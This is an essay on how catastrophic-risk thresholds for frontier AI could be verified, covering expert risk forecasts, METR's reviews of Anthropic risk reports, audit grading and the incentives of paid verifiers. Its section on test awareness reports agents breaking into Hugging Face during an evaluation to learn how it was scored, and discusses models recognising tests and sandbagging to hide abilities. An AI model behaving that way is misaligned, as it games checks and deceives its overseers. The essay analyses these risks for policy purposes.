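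In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They linked their model of each attack to two benchmarks, or standard sets of hacking tasks. Experts estimated how the number of attackers, their success rate and the other quantities would change if an AI system could solve tasks of a given difficulty, and gave a range around each estimate. A computer then repeatedly drew values from those ranges and combined them to produce a spread of possible damage instead of one figure.

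Four cybersecurity experts helped choose the scenarios, and a specialist checked each baseline. Nine experts estimated the effect of AI, but for only one of the nine scenarios. They gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. To extend the coverage, the team had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert looked through the results for implausible values.

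In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage above the baseline. The expected damage was significantly higher still for an imagined system that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. All four quantities contributed to the increase across the scenarios, and neither amateurs nor professionals consistently gained more from AI. The study advises against using its exact numbers to make decisions for now.

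The experts' estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chance of success, which cannot exceed 100%. The variation also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. The estimates were therefore least certain for the most capable systems, which a limit on catastrophic risk is meant to catch. The language models' estimates of total risk were lower and more confident than the human experts', especially at high levels of AI capability. A verifier that replaced its experts with language models to save money would probably report a lower risk with more confidence.

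Multiplying the estimates for each step also multiplies their errors. Suppose experts are 90% sure that each of four quantities lies within a factor of three of their best guess. If their errors are independent, the 90% range for the product extends a factor of nine in each direction. If the errors all go the same way, it extends a factor of 81. With independent errors, the range around a best guess of 1 in 100,000 runs from 1 in 900,000 to 1 in 11,000, which includes the limit of 1.7 in 100,000.

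One response is to claim less precision by sorting probabilities into bands that span orders of magnitude, as Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) do in a method the SaferAI team discusses. Bands this wide suit the quality of the evidence, but a developer near the edge of one would still have a lot to gain from a small change in its estimate.

Even rough numbers have the advantage that people can notice when they are wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts AI will multiply the damage from some kind of attack by ten, and the damage hardly changes, reviewers can find the error and correct it. Reviewers can't do this with a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". Cybercrime suits this kind of correction because attacks are common.

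### Forecasts of biological attacks

Biological attacks are much rarer, and their absence in recent years helps a little by limiting how high a believable estimate can be. Righetti and Halstead, also in 2025, asked how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would become if a test showed that AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The answer depends on how many people with those skills would want to start an epidemic, which no laboratory trial can measure.

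For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%. If AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it fell to 0.4%.

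Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests soon indicated that an OpenAI model had already reached it in April 2025. The experts were off by years on a question researchers could test within months. Their estimates of how many people would use such a model to start an epidemic have not been checked in a comparable way.

Even so, forecasts like these could be good enough for some decisions, because an estimate doesn't need to be as accurate when the risk is far from the limit. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points, or 120 times a risk budget of 1 in 10,000 per year. If the experts had overstated the increase fifty-fold, it would still exceed the budget. With the safeguards, the increase is 0.1 points, or ten times the budget, and if the experts had overstated that fifty-fold, the true increase would be well within the budget.

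### Asking the developer's own staff

Developers can also ask their employees what a model can do. Anthropic did so for its February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and thought the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no".

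METR still agreed with the conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but its own tests suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields, though it had been out for only a few months.

### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic's next report, published in August, covered several dangers, including misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. According to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is very unlikely,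 and that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

A conclusion that depends on many claims is reliable only if each claim is almost certain. Eight independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true have only about a 66% chance of all being true. Anthropic's argument does not depend on every claim in this way, because some claims describe backup safeguards in case others fail. But a shared mistake, such as trusting tests that a model can recognise as tests, could weaken several claims at once.

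In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training of the models to behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that the company had withheld from the public version.

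The doubt about detection matters more for a threshold than the agreement does. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and an assessment rates 95% of safe models "low". If it also rates 80% of dangerous models "low", a "low" rating reduces the chance of danger only to about 8.6%. If it rates just 5% of dangerous models "low", the rating reduces the chance to about 0.6%. A certificate would therefore mean little unless someone had checked how often the verifier's methods miss a dangerous model, perhaps by training models to misbehave and seeing whether the verifier notices.

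Reassurance based on models' limited abilities also stops being valid as they improve, and testers are already struggling to find those limits. In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from those tasks. From the available evidence, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

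By November the margin looked smaller. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Capability thresholds are supposed to be the measurable kind, yet neither the developer nor a well-informed reviewer could be sure whether the models had crossed this one.

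METR had far more access for its November work than in October, when it saw only Anthropic's internal report. Outsiders cannot easily check the conclusions METR drew from that access. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In October, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

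### When the model is studying the test

Verifiers can no longer safely assume that a model has no interest in the test itself, an assumption they normally rely on when they use a test result to predict how the model will behave later. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity evaluation at the time, and METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how it was scored. An agent that knows how a test is scored can aim for the score instead of doing what the testers wanted to measure.

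If a model can recognise tests, they can make its failure rate look far lower than it is. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test but misbehaves once in every 1,000 real tasks. If it recognises and passes 30,000 tests, the rule for failure-free trials gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000. The true rate in use is ten times higher. Another million such tests would not reveal this, because they would only measure how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

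A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The test would then give a false "safe" result even if the testers had chosen the right tasks. Anthropic says its own assessment is limited partly because its models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

More realistic tests reduce the problem but create other dangers. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A verifier has to isolate a test from the outside world and still make it look connected. Monitoring a model in ordinary use avoids that difficulty, but it can only find problems after people have started relying on the model.

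### Grading the confidence of an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits by how much trust they deserve. Its four AI Assurance Levels describe how much an auditor has been able to check for itself. The grade reflects the reliability of the findings, so a dangerous model could fail an audit with the highest grade.

At the first level, which reflects the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the developer and mostly assess a single system. At the second, they see more non-public information, accept fewer claims without checking them and examine risks across the whole company. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally possible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier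 AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

An auditor at an achievable level therefore cannot rule out that the developer is misleading it in some important way. This limits how low a risk the audit can certify. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the developer has hidden something serious, and a 1 in 100 chance that a hidden problem would lead to a catastrophe within a year, deception alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk. Further testing of the material the developer provided would not reduce that figure.

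Audits also go out of date, because a developer can change a model, the software around it or the monitoring within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. A verifier that reports every six months, as in the FRONTIER Act, would need something like this to keep its findings meaningful between reports. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that test AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits, but the paper also describes what audits cannot yet do, which goes against that interest.

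### Limits on things that can be counted

Supporters of thresholds can reply that the law need not require anyone to measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. It can instead limit a model's capabilities, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, or the failure rate of its safeguards. The rule for failure-free trials is far more useful for testing safeguards. To show that an attack gets past a filter less than once in 10,000 attempts, a verifier needs about 30,000 attempts without a success. A computer can make that many attempts quickly, but no verifier can observe 176,000 years without a catastrophe.

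However, the 30,000 attempts must resemble what real attackers would do. Attackers look for a method that works and then share it, so a verifier needs skilled people searching for weaknesses as well as a large sample.

It is harder to link the stand-in to the harm. American nuclear regulators could connect the chance of a large radioactive release to a limit on deaths because physicists had studied how such material spreads and what it does to people. For AI, how a filter's failure rate relates to the number of people killed depends on attackers who may not exist yet. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues criticise developers' current frameworks for not estimating the risk itself. Without that estimate, they argue, nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk or whether the safeguard is enough.

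A developer can also change its own capability thresholds. In August 2026, Anthropic assessed its models and updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons in the same report. Such changes can be sensible, since early definitions are often poor. But if a public body had derived the thresholds from an acceptable level of risk, it could at least say whether a new threshold was stricter or laxer than the old one.

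### Reactors also began with poor estimates

The 1975 study that gave American regulators their first estimate of a reactor's overall risk was badly flawed. It put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978 a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

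The accident at Three Mile Island improved the method's reputation. While regulations had concentrated on large pipe breaks, the study had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important sources of risk, and both played a part in the accident. The study's overall risk estimate deserved little trust, but working through the steps had shown where a plant was weak. Risk models for AI could likewise help find weaknesses long before anyone should rely on their overall estimates.

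Nuclear engineers had advantages that AI evaluators lack. Pumps and valves fail often enough to provide statistics, and they behave the same whether or not they are being inspected. Reactor designs also changed slowly enough for engineers to update their risk estimates. While those estimates were improving, detailed engineering rules and large safety margins protected the public. If AI regulators want time to improve their own estimates, they will need similar safeguards, such as mandatory protection against model theft, strict limits on what AI agents can access, and tested plans for shutting a system down.

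### Who has to prove what

When the evidence cannot show whether a model is above the limit, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Nearly every model will pass if the government has to show that the risk is too high, but nearly every powerful model will fail if the developer has to show with 95% confidence that the risk is low enough.

A law can shift the burden without mentioning it, through its choice of statistic. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that a model's yearly risk is 1 in 100,000, and a 10% chance that everyone has misunderstood the model and the risk is 1 in 100. The best guess, 1 in 100,000, is below a limit of 1.7 in 100,000. The average is

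0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000

which is about 60 times the limit. Almost all of that comes from the possibility of a misunderstanding. A rule based on the average therefore gives the developer a reason to pay for research that would rule the bad case out, whereas a rule based on the best guess lets it ignore that case. METR's conclusion in October was a best guess, and METR also doubted that the methods would have detected a higher risk, so the distinction has practical consequences.

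Some people would go further and refuse permission whenever nobody can measure the risk. This view deserves more respect than it usually gets. A regulator does not approve a drug whose maker cannot show that it is safe, even if the regulator cannot show that it is dangerous. The AI developer chose to create the risk, and many of the people who bear it did not. Delay can do great harm, including the loss of lives that a better model might have saved, but a society can usually recover from a delay and may not recover from a large enough catastrophe.

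Taken literally, though, the rule would ban even ordinary chatbots, which almost nobody considers dangerous. No developer could prove from a chatbot's record that its yearly chance of contributing to a disaster was below 1.7 in 100,000. Someone would have to decide which models were dangerous enough to need proof, and that decision would itself rest on an uncertain estimate. A ban in one country would also leave people there able to use foreign models.

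Nuclear regulators could not measure the probability of sabotage, but they still let reactors operate. They require plants to have guards and barriers, and they test these defenses with mock attacks. A government could similarly let AI developers proceed in stages, and demand stronger evidence and safeguards as a model's abilities grow. If testers could no longer find the upper limit of those abilities, the developer would have to stop until they could, or accept the restrictions meant for a more dangerous model.

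Putting the burden on developers will produce a great deal of paperwork, some of it useless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance procedures. The paper calls for developers to document how they dealt with unfavorable evidence, not just that they followed a process. A verifier could help by writing its own case against a model's safety, as well as assessing the developer's case for it.

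Voluntary promises to show that models are safe enough have not lasted. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company that stops alone may lose ground to competitors that carry on, so a duty to show that a model is safe enough would be easier to keep if the law imposed it on every company.

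## Whether verifiers stay honest when developers pay them

Evidence about a model's risk usually leaves room for judgement. A verifier has a reason to favour the developer that hired it, because it can lose next year's contract by writing a strict report, and a lenient report does it no harm unless somebody finds out.

Letting developers choose their verifier can make a dangerous model more likely to pass, even if every verifier is honest. Suppose three honest verifiers use different methods, and each has an independent 20% chance of passing a certain dangerous model. If the government picked the verifier, the model would have a 20% chance of passing. If the developer could find out how all three would judge the model and then hire the most favourable, the chance would rise to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

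### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the regulator that tested whether auditors would report more honestly under different terms.

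Under the old system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The sample was all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire a private auditor. A random half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to do the work and make a modest profit. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

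Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gas, with most readings just below it. The colleges' repeat readings showed that only 41% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

In Gujarat, the new terms cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more honestly at the plants with the new terms, so the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors. This is encouraging evidence against some researchers' view that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

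The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary), mostly in waste water and only among the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities more than 70% of the time. For readings up to 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest reports changed behaviour where a bad report had consequences, but under the FRONTIER Act a developer could perhaps ignore a failing report without being fined, so honest verifiers alone might achieve little.

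Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package and could not separate their effects, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. They tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

The experiment relied on a second reading of the smoke, which a college could take ten days later and everyone could treat as the truth. Nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe that way. A second team could repeat a verifier's capability tests and its attacks on a model's safeguards, which would expose a verifier that had skipped the work, but not one whose methods missed the same problems as everyone else's.

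### New Zealand's leaky homes

In 1993 New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a code that stated how buildings had to perform. Builders could follow an approved design or propose an alternative, if the inspector was "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that it met the code. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the law also ended local councils' monopoly on inspections by letting private certifiers compete with them. The government hoped for more innovation and better service, much as supporters of regulatory markets do.

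Mediterranean-style houses then became popular. They had no eaves, and builders often fixed the outer cladding to untreated timber without leaving a gap for drainage. In New Zealand's wetter climate, rain got trapped behind the cladding and rotted the frames. A 2009 estimate put the number of failed homes at about 42,000 (range 22,000 to 89,000) and the cost of repairing them at NZ$11.3 billion. An article on the news site interest.co.nz puts the cost of the crisis at NZ$47 billion.

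Layton thinks the reform's net cost was much lower than the NZ$11.3 billion repair bill, and does not entirely rule out a net gain. An economist would subtract from that bill both the cost of homes that would have leaked under the old rules and the benefits of the new code.

An official inquiry by Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002), in *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*, judged the law fundamentally sound but criticised its goals and its reliance on "light-handed" control. The code's moisture clause aimed to protect people from illness and injury, and gave too little weight to keeping buildings dry and durable. Developers could also liquidate their companies after selling the homes, which left owners with fewer people to sue. *Weathertight buildings and performance-based regulation* adds that local authorities reported back little about failures, and that nobody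 was clearly responsible for analysing them.

Councils paid much of the cost because the law made each negligent party liable for whatever the others could not pay, and councils could raise taxes. Mondaq's *The BIA and leaky buildings* (2012) reports that the courts left the central building regulator with little or no liability, although one council complained that the regulator had found no fault with its inspections in 1995. The government later offered to pay a quarter of approved repair costs if the council paid another quarter. Private certification had disappeared by the time Layton wrote, when 69 councils and no private organisations held the approval needed to do this work.

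The leaky homes case resembles the plans for AI in that its goal was loosely defined and years passed before anyone noticed the failures. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) note in *Weathertight buildings* that many people regard it as a textbook example of how not to introduce performance-based rules. But councils passed leaky homes too, which weakens the case as evidence about paid verifiers. *Weathertight homes*, a case study by MBIE, the government ministry responsible for building, attributes the failures to a "perfect storm" of causes. An honest inspector who did not know that the new cladding trapped water would have approved it. AI verifiers may know just as little about how a new model can fail, and changing who pays them would not fix that.

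### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies are a better test of how payment affects verifiers. From the 1970s, American financial rules used their ratings to help decide how much capital a firm had to hold against a bond. The government set the goal that financial firms should be able to survive losses, and let private agencies judge how risky each bond was.

The company issuing a bond chose the credit rating agency and paid for the rating. Issuers of mortgage securities could show a deal to several agencies and pay only the one whose rating they used. A few investment banks brought most of the deals, so an agency that disappointed one of them could lose a lot of business. In 2006, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, according to the official U.S. inquiry into the financial crisis. It later downgraded 83% of them.

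Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the payments contributed to this record, though it could also reflect honest mistakes about house prices, which many people made. In one study, the team that monitored securities after their sale judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team at the same agency that had rated them, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. In the other, an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors differed more in their ratings of the same companies when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

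The rating agencies paid little compared with the harm. Standard & Poor's settled American government claims for about $1.4 billion in 2015, and Moody's settled for $864 million in 2017. The financial crisis, which had many other causes, cost the world economy trillions of dollars.

Of the three cases, this one most resembles the likely market for AI verifiers. A few agencies served a few powerful clients, relied on models built from scarce data, and made mistakes that appeared all at once after years of calm. Concentration can help in principle, because a well-known agency has a valuable reputation to protect. But Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that even a very concentrated market needs regulatory oversight to keep reports reliable. AI verifiers are even harder to keep honest, because bonds default often enough for researchers to check ratings afterwards, whereas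 a verifier could be careless for decades without a catastrophe exposing it.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets American safety standards for aircraft but has long let people employed and paid by the manufacturers do much of the checking on its behalf.

Boeing's 737 MAX had a new flight-control system, MCAS, that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated the nose was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered the system repeatedly, and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people. American authorities grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Boeing estimated its costs at about $20 billion.

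The FAA's strict numerical limit did not apply to this failure. Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard instead of a catastrophic one, partly because it assumed pilots would respond quickly. American guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight-hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion, so the classification loosened the limit by a factor of 10,000. An AI verifier could loosen a limit in the same way by classifying a model's failure as serious but not catastrophic.

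Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. A House committee found a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of responding Boeing employees who carried out checks for the FAA reported potential undue pressure.

The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer's own safety staff certifying models for the government. The FRONTIER Act would at least use separate companies, whose staff the developer could not demote. But any verifier that relies on the developer for information could lose track of an important change, as the FAA did. Aviation also had advantages that AI lacks, including decades of detailed standards and a regulator with many engineers. Congress kept the delegation after the crashes, but a 2020 law gave the FAA more say over who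 may act for it and set penalties for supervisors who interfere with them.

### Paying verifiers to look harder

Bova and colleagues warn against paying verifiers only for what they catch, based on a game theory model in which a verifier chooses high or low effort. Low effort never catches an unsafe developer, while high effort costs one unit more and, in their main example, has a 60% chance of catching one.

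Developers see how much effort the verifier makes before they act. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the verifier makes an effort. Skipping precautions makes a developer faster, and the first to finish wins a large prize. But an unsafe developer risks a disaster that would destroy its gains, and if the verifier catches the developer, it has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one.

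The government can pay the verifier in three ways. It can pay a flat fee, pay a bounty for each unsafe developer caught, or pay a fee that it takes back if the verifier misses something. Bova and colleagues call the last scheme "vigilant incentives". With a payment of 1.2 units, the verifier's profit is as follows:

| Payment | Verifier's effort | Developers always safe | Developers always unsafe | Developers safe only under high effort |
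|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | High | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Flat fee | Low | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty | High | −1 | −0.28 | −1 |
| Bounty | Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vigilant | High | 0.2 | −0.57 | 0.2 |
| Vigilant | Low | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

A flat fee doesn't make the verifier work harder, because low effort always earns it one unit more than high effort. A bounty, which the government pays only for results, also fails. When the verifier works hard, developers that respond to its effort behave safely, so it has nobody to catch. A larger bounty wouldn't solve this. With a bounty of 3 units, high effort would earn 0.8 units against developers that are always unsafe, but it would still lose 1 unit against those that respond.

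Vigilant incentives are effective when developers respond. With a fee of 1.2, a hard-working verifier keeps the fee and makes 0.2 after costs, while a lazy one misses the unsafe developers, loses the fee and makes nothing. The fee is large enough because it exceeds the extra cost of high effort, as it has to.

Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 verifiers and 50 developers that tend to copy whoever earns most. Under vigilant incentives, many verifiers made the effort in situations where developers would otherwise take more risk than society wanted, but some still did not. If developers became safe regardless of the verifier, verifiers again earned more by making little effort, and unsafe behaviour could return once they did so.

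In the model, a government regulator with the same 60% detection rate reduced risk more than the private verifiers did. But it also slowed developers down in cases where society would have preferred speed, so the private market came out better on balance. People who care mainly about preventing catastrophe may weigh this result differently, and Bova and colleagues find that over-regulation matters much less once the harm to outsiders is large.

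The model assumes that the government always discovers when a verifier has missed something. Suppose instead that it discovers only a fraction d of the misses. A lazy verifier then keeps its fee the rest of the time, and effort pays only if

fee × d > extra cost of effort

If careful work costs a verifier an extra $10 million a year per developer and the government discovers 1 miss in 20, the government has to put more than $200 million a year at stake for each developer. It could reach that figure partly by taking back several years' fees at once.

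Developers in the model cannot choose their verifier, but Bova and colleagues expect that real developers would pay more to verifiers they thought would judge them favourably. If a verifier could charge $20 million more a year for being lenient, the government would have to outweigh a gap of $30 million instead of $10 million. The model also leaves out collusion and the possibility that verifiers come to share the industry's view of the risks.

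### Assignment, pooled fees and repeat tests

The government can remove the developer's influence most directly by assigning the verifier and setting the fee. If verification cost $15 million for each of six developers, the government could collect $90 million from them and pay the verifiers itself. A developer could then no longer use its next contract to reward a lenient verifier or punish a strict one.

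Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on one another. Even on a random assignment, an auditor will probably skip some of the work if the fee doesn't cover it, and may keep the extra money if the fee is generous but no one supervises the work. Repeat readings alone are a weak check if plants can still choose auditors known for leniency.

Assigning verifiers to developers would weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to improve methods, because a verifier with a better test could not use it to win clients. The government could preserve some competition by giving more work to verifiers whose findings others had reproduced. Assignments might need to last several years, since a new verifier takes time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors.

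Such a reform has little precedent. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted law that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. The U.S. Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign rating agencies to certain new securities, but the final law required regulators to study the idea first, and they never adopted it.

Repeat tests would have to be more frequent for AI developers than they were for plants in Gujarat. An audit team there could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, a team with 15 plants would have only about a 4% chance of no repeat visits. At the same rate, a verifier with two frontier developers would have a 64% chance of no repeat tests. Because there are so few frontier developers, the government could afford to repeat part of every assessment.

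Financial auditing shows what supervision can do when clients still choose and pay their auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created an oversight board in 2002 that registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of public companies. *Financial Assurance* (2024), from the Commerce Department agency NTIA, lists a similar board among proposals for AI. In its 2023 inspections, the audit board found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed. It picks many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, two decades of inspections had not made auditors reliably thorough.

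Making developers change verifiers every few years would help less than it seems. Gujarat's old rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still common. A new auditor needs future clients as much as the old one did. If the market had only three AI verifiers, each could also expect its former clients to come back.

Individual evaluators also have conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies that develop it. An evaluator with $2 million in a developer's shares would lose $100,000 if a failing report cut the share price by 5%. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of these financial interests, waiting periods for staff who move between verifiers and developers, and limits on the other services a verifier can sell its clients. They also suggest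 publishing the terms on which a developer hires its auditor.

### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 adopts some of these remedies but leaves the choice of verifier to the developer:

| Remedy | July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Assignment by government | No. The developer retains a licensed verifier |
| Pooled fees | No. Payment for a yearly compliance audit may not depend on its result |
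| Repeat tests | The Under Secretary may order another assessment to check earlier findings |
| Rotation | Not required |
| Liability for negligence | No. Verifiers are immune except for some wilful misconduct |
| Loss of licence | Yes, for example if a model falls short and the verifier gave no adequate warning |

The bill's rule on payment applies only to the auditors who check each year whether a developer has followed its own framework. The bill also bars those auditors and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. It sets no matching rule for the licensed verifiers who judge whether the framework is good enough, though the Commerce Department would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for them and could include one. Even if the fee is the same for a pass and a fail, a developer can still hire somebody else next time.

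The bill lets the Under Secretary order a developer to obtain a repeat assessment. This power could be valuable, but the bill doesn't require a different verifier to do the assessment. In Gujarat, the repeat readings came from colleges that had no clients among the plants in the sample. Congress could copy that by reserving repeat assessments for government testers or organisations that take no money from developers.

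Losing its licence would be the main threat to a careless verifier, but that threat becomes less believable as the number of verifiers shrinks. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it over its work for Enron, which reduced the five big international firms to four and gave regulators a strong reason to avoid losing another. The bill's exception for verifiers that gave a warning could also lead a verifier to protect itself by listing dozens of weaknesses in every report, and the important one might be hard to find.

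The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, report each year on how independent the verifiers are and what keeps new ones out. Congress could use the reports to spot a problem, but by then developers and verifiers would have settled into their arrangements.

### Whether victims should be able to sue a verifier

Under the bill, nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, with one exception. If the catastrophe killed or seriously physically injured someone, the victim or their representatives could sue for wilful misconduct, but they would need clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed its legal obligations and the government's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The exception doesn't cover property damage, so if a verifier knowingly passed a dangerous model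 that then did $10 billion of damage without injuring anyone, the property's owners could not sue it.

Supporters of legal immunity for verifiers argue that few organisations would do the work without it. A verifier might earn $15 million from a client whose model could do $100 billion of damage. After a disaster, lawyers would sue everyone involved, and a jury that knew the outcome might find almost any test inadequate. New Zealand's councils, for example, have ended up paying for mistakes in other people's work that they had checked. If verifiers were immune, victims of an AI disaster could still sue the developer, which is usually much richer than its verifier.

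Something like this happened in 2010, when Congress removed a legal protection for rating agencies, allowing investors to sue them over ratings quoted in the official documents for a bond sale. The large agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings. Because the rules required ratings in the documents for many asset-backed bonds, public sales of those bonds stalled, and within days the Securities and Exchange Commission waived the requirement. The agencies were established firms with other business to fall back on, and they may have refused partly to put pressure on the government, but the episode shows that firms can follow through on a threat to withdraw.

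The argument for immunity is stronger for large firms than for small ones. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a client's model causes a catastrophe, and a 1 in 5 chance that a court then makes the verifier pay everything it has. A specialist firm with $50 million in assets would have an expected loss of $10,000 a year, which should not keep it out of the market. A large accounting or engineering group with $10 billion would have an expected loss of $2 million a year, perhaps as much as it earned from the client. Immunity would therefore do most to attract the firms with the most assets, which are also the firms that the threat of a lawsuit would make most careful.

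Immunity also makes a verifier's failures harder to uncover, however wealthy the verifier is. Lawsuits force companies to hand over internal documents, which can show whether an assessor ignored a warning. Even in a case of wilful misconduct, the bill would delay that process until the verifier had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. The government could see a verifier's supporting materials on request, but the public could not get them under freedom of information law.

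Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the vigilant incentives they recommend could also discourage businesses from becoming verifiers, because missing a single danger could ruin them. They suggest that governments may have to pay verifiers to take part.

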